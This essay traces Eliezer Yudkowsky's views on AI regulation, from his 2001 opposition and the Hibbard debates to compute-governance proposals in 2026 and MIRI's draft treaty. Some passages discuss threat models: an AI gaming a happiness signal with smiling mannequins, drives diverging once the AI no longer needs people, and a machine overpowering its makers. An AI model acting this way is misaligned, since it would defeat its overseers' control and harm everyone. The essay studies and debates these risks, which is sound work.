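Yudkowsky was also sure that legislators would choose the wrong rules. He said that every compulsory design feature he had heard proposed resembled the built-in laws that forbid robots to harm people in Isaac Asimov's stories, and was always "unbreakable" or "nonremovable". He thought such rules appealed to people because they pictured an AI as a resentful human servant who would rebel if freed. He believed that an AI would have no such resentment unless somebody built it in, and that an AI that did want to do harm would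 eventually get around any rule. He therefore wanted the machine to treat its programmers' statements about its goals as evidence of what they meant, so that it could notice and correct their errors. He feared that a legislator would see this as a loophole and forbid it.

Yudkowsky argued that even a good theory of safety would be hard to turn into law. An inspector can check whether a self-copying device encrypts its blueprint, as the Foresight Institute's nanotechnology guidelines recommend, but nobody could check whether an AI's programmers had been honest with themselves when they told it what was good. He compared such a law to one requiring programmers to write modular code, which would lead incompetent programmers to write code that only looked modular. He did not believe anyone could write legal requirements that a court could verify and that would guarantee a Friendly AI.

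That is a very high standard, since building codes do not guarantee that buildings stand up and are still worth having. Elsewhere in the same chapter, Yudkowsky criticizes people for rejecting a smaller risk because it isn't zero, so he should have asked whether a rule would lower the danger. He could answer that a bad rule would raise the danger, but then the dispute would be about how bad the rules would be.

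Yudkowsky's remaining objection was that official approval would stop the theory from developing. He expected to improve on his own ideas, and thought that if Congress adopted anyone's ideas, including his, political influence would replace open argument. He preferred informal pressure from people able to judge how well a project was doing. He also distrusted regulators, writing in an email quoted by Michael Butler (2000) that political bodies had almost always banned too much technology and seldom too little.

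### Bans and cheap computers

Yudkowsky thought relinquishment was worse than regulation. Joy had written that "we" must give up dangerous technologies, and Yudkowsky replied that no such "we" existed. He argued that if humanity were united enough to give up AI, it would find it easier to end world hunger. He granted that a backlash might keep human cloning rare and secretive, which could be enough for its opponents, but he thought a single success with AI anywhere would be enough to change the world. Like Kurzweil, he expected a ban to drive research underground and give the lead to less careful states or factions. He added that a ban would stop academics from spreading ideas about safety.

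His most original argument concerns the price of computing. He assumed that researchers with more computing power can be less clever, because brute force can replace insight. He pictured the intelligence needed to build an AI as a line that starts far above anyone's ability and slowly descends towards a row of peaks, which are the best current projects. AI arrives when the line touches the highest peak. He argued that faster computers do not reduce the intelligence needed to make the AI Friendly, because that is a problem of understanding.

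Yudkowsky thought that while computing was scarce, only exceptionally able people could build AI, and they might also be able to make it safe. As computing became more plentiful, people who could never solve the safety problem would be able to build it too. Eventually any good hacker might manage it, and later someone might do it by accident. Researchers could also breed programs by trial and error instead of designing them. Safety would then take up most of the work, and a project that skipped it would win. He thought humanity might survive ten leading projects in those conditions, "but not a hundred", so he wanted Friendly AI to come soon after computers first became powerful enough.

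The weak step in Yudkowsky's argument is the claim that safety gets no easier with time. Faster computers may not help, but people can learn, and once somebody has invented a theory of safety, others only have to apply it. Whether delay is dangerous depends on whether that knowledge grows faster than AI gets easier to build. Yudkowsky would reply that a ban also stops the learning. This is plausible for a ban on all AI research, but much less so for a ban on building the largest systems. His argument also requires computing power to keep growing during the delay. He dismissed the idea of stopping that growth, and said he would first like to see the world give up nuclear weapons as a test case.

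Yudkowsky also assumed that safety would take little extra work, which made regulation easier to reject. He predicted that even a project in a great hurry would spend at most a tenth as many hours on Friendliness as on the rest of the AI, so a careful project would lose little time to a careless one. If safety work takes much longer, careful projects fall behind, and the usual remedy is a rule that binds everyone.

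Selective support doesn't require political power, because even the first donor to a safety project does some good at once, while a regulation does nothing until enough people back it. Yudkowsky also wanted AI to come before nanotechnology, because a Friendly AI would help people handle nanotechnology more than nanotechnology would help them build a Friendly AI. The Singularity Institute was already practicing selective support by running its own project and trying to persuade others to adopt its ideas, but this approach can do nothing about projects whose developers reject those ideas.

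### The numbers

Yudkowsky gave an example of the danger of running away from risk. Someone who cannot tolerate any existential risk may reject a policy with a fixed 20 per cent risk in favour of one with a 5 per cent chance of no risk and a 95 per cent chance of a 90 per cent risk. The second policy's overall risk is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5 per cent, more than four times as high.

The arithmetic is right, but the result depends almost entirely on the values he chose. If a ban has a chance q of working, and the risk is r if it fails, the overall risk is (1 − q) × r. The table gives the overall risk for other values of q and r, for comparison with his 20 per cent.

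| Chance that the ban works | Risk if it fails | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 85.5% |
| 5% | 50% | 47.5% |
| 5% | 20% | 19% |
| 50% | 90% | 45% |
| 80% | 90% | 18% |

If the risk after a failed ban is 90 per cent, a ban needs about a 78 per cent chance of working to be the better choice. A ban with only a 5 per cent chance of working is still the better choice if failure leaves the risk below about 21 per cent. The example therefore shows that a ban that is unlikely to work is a bad choice when failure makes things much worse. Yudkowsky gives reasons why a failed ban would make things somewhat worse, chiefly secrecy and rogue factions, but none of these would raise the risk from 20 per cent to 90.

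Yudkowsky had used different figures a few weeks earlier, in a reply to Eugene Leitl on an email list. Leitl, who agreed with Joy, had asked only that people hold off "until we're ready". Yudkowsky (2001) compared a 99 per cent chance of a 60 per cent risk, or 59.4 per cent overall, with the same certain 20 per cent risk. He told Leitl that critics must explain why slowing down reduces risk in as much detail as he had explained why it increases risk. That is a fair demand, though his figures were plainly illustrations and he never derived them from anything.

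The conclusion depends on the 20 per cent figure as much as on the 90 per cent figure. If the path Yudkowsky preferred carried a risk of 86 per cent instead of 20, the same ban with the same poor odds would be very slightly better. He later supported an international ban. The example also leaves out the options between a ban and no rules, including licensing and inspection.

### Hibbard on who will own the machines

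Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who later faulted Kurzweil for neglecting regulation, took a middle position. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), he called the Singularity Institute's neglect of politics a fundamental error. He argued that the most powerful AIs would run on $5 billion computers owned by wealthy organisations, not on the $5,000 machines on researchers' desks. The owners would choose the AIs' values, so corporations would build AIs to pursue profit and governments would build them to pursue political and military power.

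Hibbard did not think the good intentions of researchers would change this. Organisations could hire them, buy their ideas or read their journal articles, and a government could seize the work, as he said had happened to research on cryptography in the 1970s. He thought only a public movement, like the consumer and environmental movements, would be strong enough to make the owners protect everybody's interests. It would push elected governments to regulate AI through an agency that monitored development and enforced the rules. He added that the institute's guidelines did not define words such as "good" and "mistaken", so any owner could define them to suit itself.

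Yudkowsky (2003) replied that few people want to destroy the world, and that the danger is that they will do it by accident. He argued that there was nothing to fight over, because anyone who knows how to give an AI a chosen set of values also knows how to give it a set that fairly represents humanity. If someone without that knowledge orders the machine to make money, he wrote, it will do something else, and that person will die with everyone else. He worried that large computers might let people build an AI without understanding it. He admitted that his theory of Friendliness was incomplete.

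Yudkowsky's reply covers owners who fail to control their machine and owners who control it and use it fairly, but it gives only a weak answer to the case of an owner who controls it and uses it selfishly. He found it hard to believe that anyone who had mastered such a difficult art would put it to a use "so small and mean". But people who master an art often work for someone else, and his answer relies on the good intentions of individuals, which was Hibbard's original complaint.

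Hibbard's argument also had a gap. Yudkowsky doubted that government workers could judge whether a design was safe, and Hibbard answered that people already expect them to do this for nuclear power. But engineers know a good deal about what makes a reactor safe, whereas in 2003 nobody knew what made a superintelligence safe, so inspectors would have had no standard to check a design against. Hibbard later put the burden of proof on the designers, who would have to satisfy the regulators. This helps because regulators can refuse permission without knowing the right answer, but it turns regulation into a moratorium until a designer can show that a design is safe.

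The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thought the two men mostly disagreed about how fast machines would improve. Regulators would have time to act if progress was gradual, but not if one machine improved itself in a hard takeoff. Hibbard agreed, and expected years or decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and the Singularity. He also thought regulation would be counterproductive until machines showed real intelligence, so in 2003 neither he nor Yudkowsky wanted AI regulated.

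Hibbard thought that prohibition was impossible in the longer run, and that without regulation the chance of an unsafe AI was close to 100 per cent. He based that figure on little more than the motives of powerful organisations. He had a better answer to the claim that rules would hold back honest projects and let outlaws win. Outlaws, he argued, would have to hide their computers, experts and network use, which is expensive. He called the possibility that some countries would not regulate AI "a disturbing problem", and hoped that democracies would be richer and develop AI first.

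### One enforceable rule

Yudkowsky then challenged advocates of AI regulation to name one specific regulation, in enough detail to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity if a government tried to enforce it. He said that every advocate so far had failed to do this. Hibbard attempted it on 29 May 2003, after saying that he had no practical experience of regulation.

Hibbard's draft regulation covered any machine that learns and can perform at least 10^15 operations a second. It required such a machine to have "human happiness" as its only initial value. Experts on human behaviour would train a program to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and the AI would learn to do whatever produced more happiness. People could apply for exemptions for harmless programs that needed as much computing power.

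Hibbard offered two ways to enforce this. Under the strict one, only a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project could build such machines. Under the looser one, private projects could get licences if they accepted inspectors in their design teams. Either way, the authorities would concentrate on hardware, because chips are everywhere but come from only a few factories. Powerful chips would either stop working when too many were connected without an inspection certificate or be allowed only in inspected computer centres. The police would cultivate informers among outlaw designers, and treaties would set up an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy. Hibbard also listed developments that could defeat the plan, such as a program that reached human-level intelligence with a ten-thousandth of his threshold.

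Yudkowsky attacked the happiness clause, writing that a machine could satisfy it by drugging everyone or by filling space with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" with happy expressions. He argued that the machine would behave well while it was too weak to replace people, and inspectors would see nothing wrong. Hibbard answered that an intelligent machine would learn what happiness really involves, including family, freedom and meaningful work. He wrote that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice pleased him, but he had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

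Yudkowsky had the stronger argument. A machine can know what makes people happy and still pursue the signal its designers rewarded. Hibbard cares about his wife as well as the sound of her voice, so he doesn't want a doll, but his draft gave the machine no comparable concern. The draft was also the kind of rule Yudkowsky had predicted in 2001, one that might kill everyone even though it sounds humane and officials could check it.

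Hibbard was slow to concede. In 2006 he objected that a superintelligence would not mistake tiny smiling pictures for people, and that he had by then replaced the fixed recogniser with one that keeps learning from human agreement. Yudkowsky revisited the dispute in *Magical Categories*. In 2012 Hibbard wrote "The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column", about the column in which he had first proposed the idea. According to Hibbard's list of his own writings, that December he won the Singularity Institute's prize for a paper on AI safety and became a research associate there.

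The rest of the draft has held up better, because Yudkowsky's mannequin example is an objection to telling a machine to maximise smiles, not to the idea that a government can count chips. Most of the enforcement plan would still work if the happiness clause were replaced with a rule that nobody may build the machine until they can show it is safe.

### The charge of contempt

Hibbard thought the institute's supporters despised the public. They reminded him of Marxists he had argued with in the 1960s and 1970s, who also claimed to serve humanity while looking down on ordinary people. He had in mind a message in which Samantha Atkins (2003) wrote that most Americans believe in demons, cannot find Iraq on a map and barely understand simple algebra, and another in which Yudkowsky wrote that "there is no divine right of democracy" and that Congress cannot understand how little it knows.

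The charge fits Atkins. Yudkowsky's point was narrower, and it is correct, because a majority vote cannot make a faulty design work. But whether to risk everyone's life is a separate question from how to build the machine, and people who have forgotten their algebra still have a claim to be asked about the risk. Hibbard wanted the public "involved and consenting" for this reason. Yudkowsky's plan for an AI that represents the whole species does not meet that demand, because nobody would have asked people before building the AI, even though it might treat them fairly.

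In *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hibbard (2006) asked whether the institute meant to build AI before anyone else and have it take over the world before governments could react, and if not, how it would enforce its design without governments. Yudkowsky's earlier writing gave some grounds for the question. In 2001 he had thought it likely that a Friendly AI would become something like an operating system for the Solar System and offer each living person a six-billionth share of it, though he insisted that the AI would decide this, not its programmers. In the same work he had warned regulators that "I have a bright idea, so give me power over others" is a bad way to run a society.

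### Who controls frontier AI in 2026

Hibbard was right about who would own the machines, and nobody has built a leading model in a basement. Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that the seven AI models with the highest estimated training computation all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google, although about half of the notable models in the underlying database have no estimate. According to Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, about twice the price of Hibbard's imaginary computer.

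It is less clear that Hibbard was right about the values. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes a stage of training that teaches models to be helpful, honest and harmless, among other things. The company chose those values, as Hibbard predicted, but they are not simply profit. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) also mentions "our uncertainties about alignment", which is closer to Yudkowsky's worry that the builders will not get what they asked for, a danger that can exist in the same company as the one Hibbard described.

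Yudkowsky's prediction that AI would spread has held up in a different form. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with suitable computers can then run and alter it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far these open models trail closed ones by finding the first day that a publicly available closed model matched an open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the real gap could be wider.

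Other measures give similar results. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the gap at about four months, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer one for hacking and computer security. Even a model that far behind can do damage. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a controlled test in which the open model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

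If only the closed companies stopped for six months, open developers could catch up, unless their own progress depends on the closed models. This supports Yudkowsky's point about handing over the lead. But the outlaws he had in mind were rogue states and lone hackers, and the best open models come from companies with offices and large computers, which a government can regulate as easily as OpenAI. Publishing weights spreads the ability to use a model much further than the ability to train the next one. Publication is also hard to undo, so a rule about it would have to apply before release. Mozilla reports that Washington debated banning open weights in 2026 and decided against it.

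Hibbard's threshold is out of date. He set it at 25 times the power of the largest installation he mentioned, and a single Nvidia H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022, now reaches about 10^15 operations a second at the reduced precision AI uses. His idea of watching large sites is less dated, but it would miss most of the world's AI computing power. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that just over sixty very large data centres, some still under construction, amount to about 12 million H100s. That is only about 27 per cent of the world total. Jurisdiction would be less of a problem for inspectors. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, so those two governments could cover most of it.

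Yudkowsky's argument about cheap computing is harder to judge. In 2001 he guessed that the world's networked computing power doubled about every nine months. Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, if training stopped for two years but chip production continued, nearly eleven times as much computing power would be available to whoever resumed first. This is a good reason to include chip production in any long moratorium.

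But Kaplan writes that models' recent gains in ability have come mainly from better algorithms rather than more computing power, and that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is more than nine times that number. A legal limit on training operations would therefore allow more capable models every year, as Hibbard feared when he listed efficient programs among his wild cards. Better algorithms also reduce the skill and money needed to build a model of a given ability, which strengthens Yudkowsky's argument that waiting allows less careful people to build AI.

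Researchers find algorithms by running experiments on computers. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research computing to the power 0.45. He concludes that growth in research computing explains much of Anthropic's recent speed-up, and that this favours rules restricting research computing.

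Dean and Larsen (2026) offer a more serious answer to Yudkowsky's challenge than Hibbard could. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, they propose that companies log every job their chips run, so that auditors can check what share of their computing goes to making models more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66 to 20 per cent. If labour and total computing stayed the same, Tadepalli's formula implies that progress would continue at a little under 60 per cent of its former speed. Dean and Larsen admit that companies could cheat their basic method, but they think extra measures could hold the error to about 6 per cent.

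Kaplan also discusses a rule suggested by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Companies would set common limits based partly on how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, and would not pass each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan sees drawbacks in that measure, and it doesn't count what a model gains from later training. Neither proposal requires a court to decide whether a machine is Friendly, so both avoid Yudkowsky's objection about verification, but for the same reason neither makes a machine safe. Both would only delay development, and in 2001 Yudkowsky thought delay made a good outcome less likely.

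Hibbard also wanted inspectors with legal authority, but the nearest equivalents in 2026 are outside evaluators whom companies invite in. One of them, METR, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster, which may well be true, and METR was free to publish its broad conclusions. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. This is the kind of informal pressure Yudkowsky preferred, and it lets the company decide how much of the evidence the public sees.

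## Yudkowsky's change of mind, from the fastest route to an international ban

In 1996 Yudkowsky expected superintelligence to be harmless. By 2001 he thought a badly designed one could kill everyone, but he opposed legal limits on AI. He changed his mind about the law some twenty years later, and in 2023 he asked governments to stop every large AI training run in the world and to destroy data centres that broke the rule. He has written at length about his own mistakes, so readers can trace which beliefs changed and when.

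### The case for speed

In November 1996, aged seventeen, Yudkowsky (1996) announced on an email list that he had published an essay, *Staring into the Singularity*. Its "Interim Meaning Of Life" was to get to the Singularity as fast as possible. Two weeks later, in a discussion headed "Singularity-worship", he explained why he was not worried. He argued that people pursue most goals for the sake of other goals, and that it helps a mind to be able to question whether a goal is justified. A much greater intelligence would question all its goals, including any its makers had built in, and would look for one that needed no further justification. He thought such a goal would hold for every mind, so the machine would be ethical. It would know if human lives had objective meaning, and if they had none, he did not care, ethically speaking, whether people "get ground up for spare atoms".

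In 1999 Yudkowsky (1999) set up a mailing list for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity quickly. Its rules excluded discussion of ethics, with small exceptions, and of whether a future was desirable in principle.

Yudkowsky (2000) was a little less sure by the time of *The Singularitarian Principles*. He called it "probably true" that a superintelligence would be super-ethical, but said it was unknown whether its ethics would look like kindness. He still wanted speed, because he expected someone to create either a superweapon or a superintelligence eventually, and a superintelligence could at least have a conscience. He thought delay would leave a later generation with the same choice while people died of old age, and he noted that all four of his grandparents were still alive. Even if superintelligence were certain to exterminate humanity, he thought dying to create something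 better would be less pointless than dying of old age or in a war.

Yudkowsky feared a war fought with nanotechnology, a war he considered inevitable once the weapons existed. He still opposed regulating nanotechnology, because he expected a law against one technology to become a precedent for laws against the rest, and because he could not rule out that AI would need nanotechnology for its hardware. He compared suppressing technologies to trying "to steer a car by shooting out the tires".

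In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) aimed to build a self-improving AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005, so that it would arrive before nanotechnology. He told supporters to be ready to oppose regulation of AI, or to evade it if it passed, and he considered moving the project to Australia or, if necessary, China. The international ban he now supports is meant to prevent developers from relocating in this way.

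Much of Yudkowsky's urgency came from his forecast about nanotechnology. If a war was likely to kill everyone soon after 2010, even a very risky superintelligence might have been worth rushing to build, but no one developed the nanotechnological weapons he feared.

### What he thought he had got wrong

In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky reconstructs an argument he made in 1997. If life has no meaning, every outcome has zero value, so this possibility makes no difference to any decision. People should therefore act as if life has a meaning. They have failed to find it, so they should build a superintelligence that can. Anyone who objects that the machine might wipe out humanity must think either that this would be right or that nothing is right, and if nothing is right, building the machine cannot be wrong.

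Yudkowsky later decided that his 1997 argument depended on an assumption he had never noticed. He had taken "right" to mean something that would compel any mind that understood it. If it doesn't, human lives could matter a great deal to humans and not at all to the machine. The argument left out this possibility, which now frightens him.

Yudkowsky's earlier view collapsed in late 2002, as he describes in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008). He looked back at his 1997 designs and saw that they would have been fatal, to the extent that they were coherent enough to do anything. He had acknowledged the risk of a fundamental mistake for years, but had never felt that "Nature was allowed to kill me". He had judged his project against its rivals, when even the best project in the world could fail. In *Beyond the Reach of God*, he traces the error to "a disbelief in the Future's vulnerability".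 He concluded that he should have refused to proceed until he knew it was safe.

The AI researcher Shane Legg commented that making an AI safe would probably take longer than building the first powerful one, so a group that insisted on safety was unlikely to finish first. Yudkowsky answered that people had to stop thinking about their rivals to see what the problem required. That may be good advice for a researcher, but Legg was right about the race, because a rule that Yudkowsky applied only to himself could not stop anyone else. In 2010 Legg helped to found DeepMind, which became one of the leading AI companies.

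### Why good values would not come by themselves

Yudkowsky (2006) set out his new view of machine minds in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter he drafted for a book on global catastrophes published in 2008. He argued that people imagine an AI by consulting their own minds. This works for imagining other humans, because all humans share the same basic machinery. But he held that the space of possible minds is enormous, and that two AI designs could differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia.

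His example is the old magazine cover on which a giant insect carries off a woman. Someone might defend the picture by saying that an advanced insect would notice that human skin is softer than shell and re-engineer itself to prefer skin. Yudkowsky asks why it would want to, since an insect that likes shells will judge the change by that preference. The same applies to the machine he had imagined in 1996. A mind that can rewrite its goals still needs some goal by which to choose the new ones, so greater intelligence alone gives it no reason to move towards human values.

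Makers would therefore have to put the values in, which is difficult because people want many things they rarely mention. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines a device that grants wishes literally. A man whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks it to get her far away from the building, and it blows up the building, throwing her body clear. He can add that she must be alive, but then he also has to specify that she must be uninjured, and so on. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that leaving out a single value could ruin the rest. A machine that had every human value except a dislike of boredom might fill the future with one excellent experience, repeated forever.

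Yudkowsky had hoped to avoid writing such a list. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that an AI should work out what people would want if they knew more and thought better, and then act on whatever they would agree about. The proposal doesn't include a method for giving a machine this goal.

That became the central difficulty once companies began to train AI systems instead of designing them. In the 2006 draft, Yudkowsky described researchers who build an intelligent program from parts that work, without deeply understanding the whole, and assume it will be friendly. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of his institute, argue that the whole industry now works this way. Training repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers so that the model's outputs score better. Engineers understand the adjustment procedure, but they cannot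 tell from the finished numbers what goals the model has.

Yudkowsky and Soares support this with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but it produced people who like sweet food and sex, and who later invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. Nobody could have predicted those inventions from what natural selection favoured. They likewise expect a trained AI to acquire drives that correlate with high scores during training but stop doing so once the AI has more options.

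### From a private rule to a public one

Yudkowsky did not at first conclude that governments should intervene. In the 2008 chapter, he sorted strategies by how many people had to cooperate. A local strategy needs only enough talent, will and money in one place, such as when a single team builds a safe AI. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large group, such as a legislature or the world's governments, to act together. A unanimous strategy fails if even one person or small group defects.

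Yudkowsky thought majoritarian strategies could work for AI only if no single defector could cause a global catastrophe. In that case, a law might penalise researchers whose machines caused damage, and it would be enough for most AIs to be safe. But he still thought a hard takeoff likely, in which case everything would depend on the first AI. Stopping AI altogether would then require unanimity, which he called impossible. He preferred the local strategy of getting the first AI right.

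In 2016, Yudkowsky was still sceptical about using law to restrain AI. In the interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the science journalist John Horgan asked what he would do as king of the world. Yudkowsky imagined a well-paid secret research project on an island, and said he could not see how any reasonable decree would delay AI for long when computers were everywhere.

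Two things had changed by 2023. His institute, by then called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had failed to solve the technical problem, and he no longer expected anyone to solve it in time, which ruled out the local strategy. The leading AI systems also now needed thousands of specialised chips in large buildings. Ordinary computers were still everywhere, but they could not train such systems. A few governments could enforce a ban without everyone's consent if they controlled nearly all the places where a superintelligence could be built. Other people worried about AI were also reconsidering whether to try to slow it down. AI Impacts' *Let’s think about slowing down AI* collected the usual reasons for not trying, including that persuading enough people was absurdly ambitious.

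Yudkowsky, like Kurzweil, refused to sign the open letter of March 2023, but he thought a six-month pause was too little, while Kurzweil had thought it was too much. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023), published in *Time* that month, he called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wanted states to close the big clusters of chips, track every chip sold, and limit the computing power used in any training run, lowering the limit as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wrote, the others should be willing to destroy it with an airstrike. He did not propose using nuclear weapons, but he wanted nuclear powers to accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

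### The institute's treaty

In 2003 Yudkowsky challenged advocates of regulation to name one enforceable rule that would help. MIRI has since proposed rules of its own. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, sets out a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10^24 operations. Developers would have to declare training runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations and let inspectors monitor them. People could keep using existing models. OpenAI is estimated to have used about nine hundred times the proposed maximum to train GPT-6 Astra.

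The treaty would be enforced mainly through hardware. Anyone with more computing power than sixteen H100 chips would have to register it and keep it in a monitored facility, and inspectors would track new chips from the factory. A small hidden cluster would not be much of a threat under present methods, because sixteen H100s, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations even if they ran continuously at full efficiency. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a stricter limit of eight of the best chips of 2024. Inspectors would have a great deal to count under either limit, since the world has the equivalent of roughly 44 million H100s, based on Liang's data-centre figures.

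Better algorithms would weaken any fixed limit, so the treaty also restricts research into more efficient training. This restriction is relinquishment in Joy's sense, and it would be the hardest part of the treaty for inspectors to check, because satellites can spot a chip factory but not an idea for a better algorithm written in a notebook. Testing such an idea, however, usually takes large computers.

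States that refuse to join would lose access to chips. If one of them appeared to be building a superintelligence, members could sabotage the project through computer networks and, as a last resort, disable or destroy the hardware. The coalition would thus use force to get the unanimity that Yudkowsky had thought unattainable in 2008. Using force is much easier to imagine against a small country than against China or the United States, which is why Scher and colleagues want those two countries to lead the coalition. They acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

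How much force is justified depends on how likely disaster is. Suppose that bombing a data centre carries a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear war that would kill half of humanity. The expected loss is 5 per cent of everyone alive, so to break even on lives, the strike must reduce the chance of extinction by at least 5 percentage points. If the site had only a one in ten chance of producing a superintelligence, the superintelligence would have to be at least 50 per cent likely to kill everyone, and that assumes no one else would build it afterwards. Inspections and export controls can be justified with less confidence. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) cites an estimate by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton of a 10 per cent chance of extinction within twenty years, which would be ample reason for both.

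### What he keeps of transhumanism

Yudkowsky has not come to oppose technology in general. He told Horgan that he would like to live for a very long time, and that his doubts about living longer than a few trillion years came from physics. He had stopped using the word "Singularity" because it had come to mean too many things. He also rejected Kurzweil's merger of humans and machines as a route to the first superhuman minds. As an analogy, he said that a century after the first cars, engineers could barely begin to put a robotic exoskeleton on a horse, and a car would still be faster.

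In the *Time* article, Yudkowsky said he might allow one exception to the ban, for AI trained only on problems in biology and biotechnology and kept from learning to talk or plan. He would drop the exception if it made the ban harder to agree on. This exception would answer much of Kurzweil's objection about cancer patients.

He also wants people to become more intelligent before they build anything more intelligent than themselves. As early as December 2002 he wrote that he would like to see research organisations work on enhancing human intelligence, with at least a hundred million dollars a year to begin. But in the 2008 chapter he doubted that enhancement would arrive in time, and compared it to inflating a bird to the size of a Boeing 747 when it would be easier to build the aeroplane. Under a ban on superintelligence, enhancement would no longer have to outpace AI development. Yudkowsky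 and Soares now suggest that enhanced people might solve the alignment problem, which they think is too hard for people as they are.

Enhanced humans would at least begin with human values, which he cannot put into a machine. But in 2008 he warned that radical enhancement could drive people mad, and that a malevolent enhanced person might be creative enough to build a self-improving AI. The plan is also slow. If it took forty years, about 2.2 billion people would die in the meantime at the rate of 150,000 a day that he quoted in 2000, though ordinary medical progress would save some of them. He gave such deaths then as a reason to hurry, but he now thinks hurrying would kill the same people sooner, along with everyone else.

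### Is doom so certain?

MIRI's researchers write that they expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence "with anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods". Many people who accept that the danger is real think the researchers are far too confident.

The argument from the huge space of possible minds proves less than it seems to. Most possible computer programs are useless, yet programmers write useful ones, because they don't pick programs at random. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) applies this point to training. Among the networks that fit a set of training examples, those that would fail on new examples vastly outnumber those that would succeed. Judging by the numbers alone, training should hardly ever work, but it works very well. The result depends on which networks training tends to find, and those may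 be ones with the goals their makers wanted.

Yudkowsky can reply that a machine can succeed on new examples of the same kind without having the right goal. Many goals would produce the same good behaviour in every situation a company can test, but different behaviour once the machine no longer needed people. This is a serious reply, but it is a better argument for uncertainty than for near-certainty. Nobody has a theory that predicts which of those goals training will produce. Yudkowsky's comparison with evolution is only one case, and in that case nobody was watching the results and correcting them.

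Another dispute is about speed. In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson expected many AI systems to improve together, sharing innovations, with no single machine leaping ahead. Yudkowsky later explained the disagreement to Horgan using a number, k. Suppose an AI improves itself by some amount, and this lets it find further improvements k times as large. If k stays above 1, the gains grow until the machine is superintelligent, but if k is below 1, they run out. The total gain is then twice the first one if k is 0.5, and ten times the first one if k is 0.9. Yudkowsky thought k was probably above 1, because evolution got from apes to humans without exponentially larger brains and computers had passed the best human chess players without stalling.

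Those examples make it unlikely that progress stops at the human level, but they give little indication of how long each round takes. If every round requires months of experiments on large computers, people will see many intermediate systems and can learn from their failures. Yudkowsky answers that the lessons may not carry over. Some machine will be the first that can overpower its makers, and no earlier machine will have been tested in that position. This is true whether progress is gradual or sudden, but gradual progress gives people far more chances to notice that their methods do not work, and to stop.

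Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested another approach in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). People could build AI as a tool with no goals of its own, which would work out answers and show them to its user, as a map program suggests a route. The institute's director agreed that it had not answered this clearly in writing. Companies have since begun selling AI agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, which is part of the answer. Karnofsky's tools might still be safer, but someone would have to forbid the agents.

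In 2008 a reader called Cormac asked Yudkowsky how much his "gross past failures" had affected his confidence in his current thinking. The question is fair, because Yudkowsky was sure in 1996 that superintelligence would be ethical and sure in 2000 that nanotechnology would lead to war. He would say that he has corrected the reasoning that misled him, and that the people building the machine should bear the burden of proof. His record is a good reason to discount his certainty but no reason to think the machines are safe, especially since his worst mistake was to assume that they would be.

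He also told Horgan that his institute's work would be unnecessary if there were no intelligence explosion, if the methods that control weaker AI also worked on stronger AI, or if moral truths motivated every mind that understood them. Researchers can begin to test only the second of these conditions.

### How models behaved in 2025 and 2026

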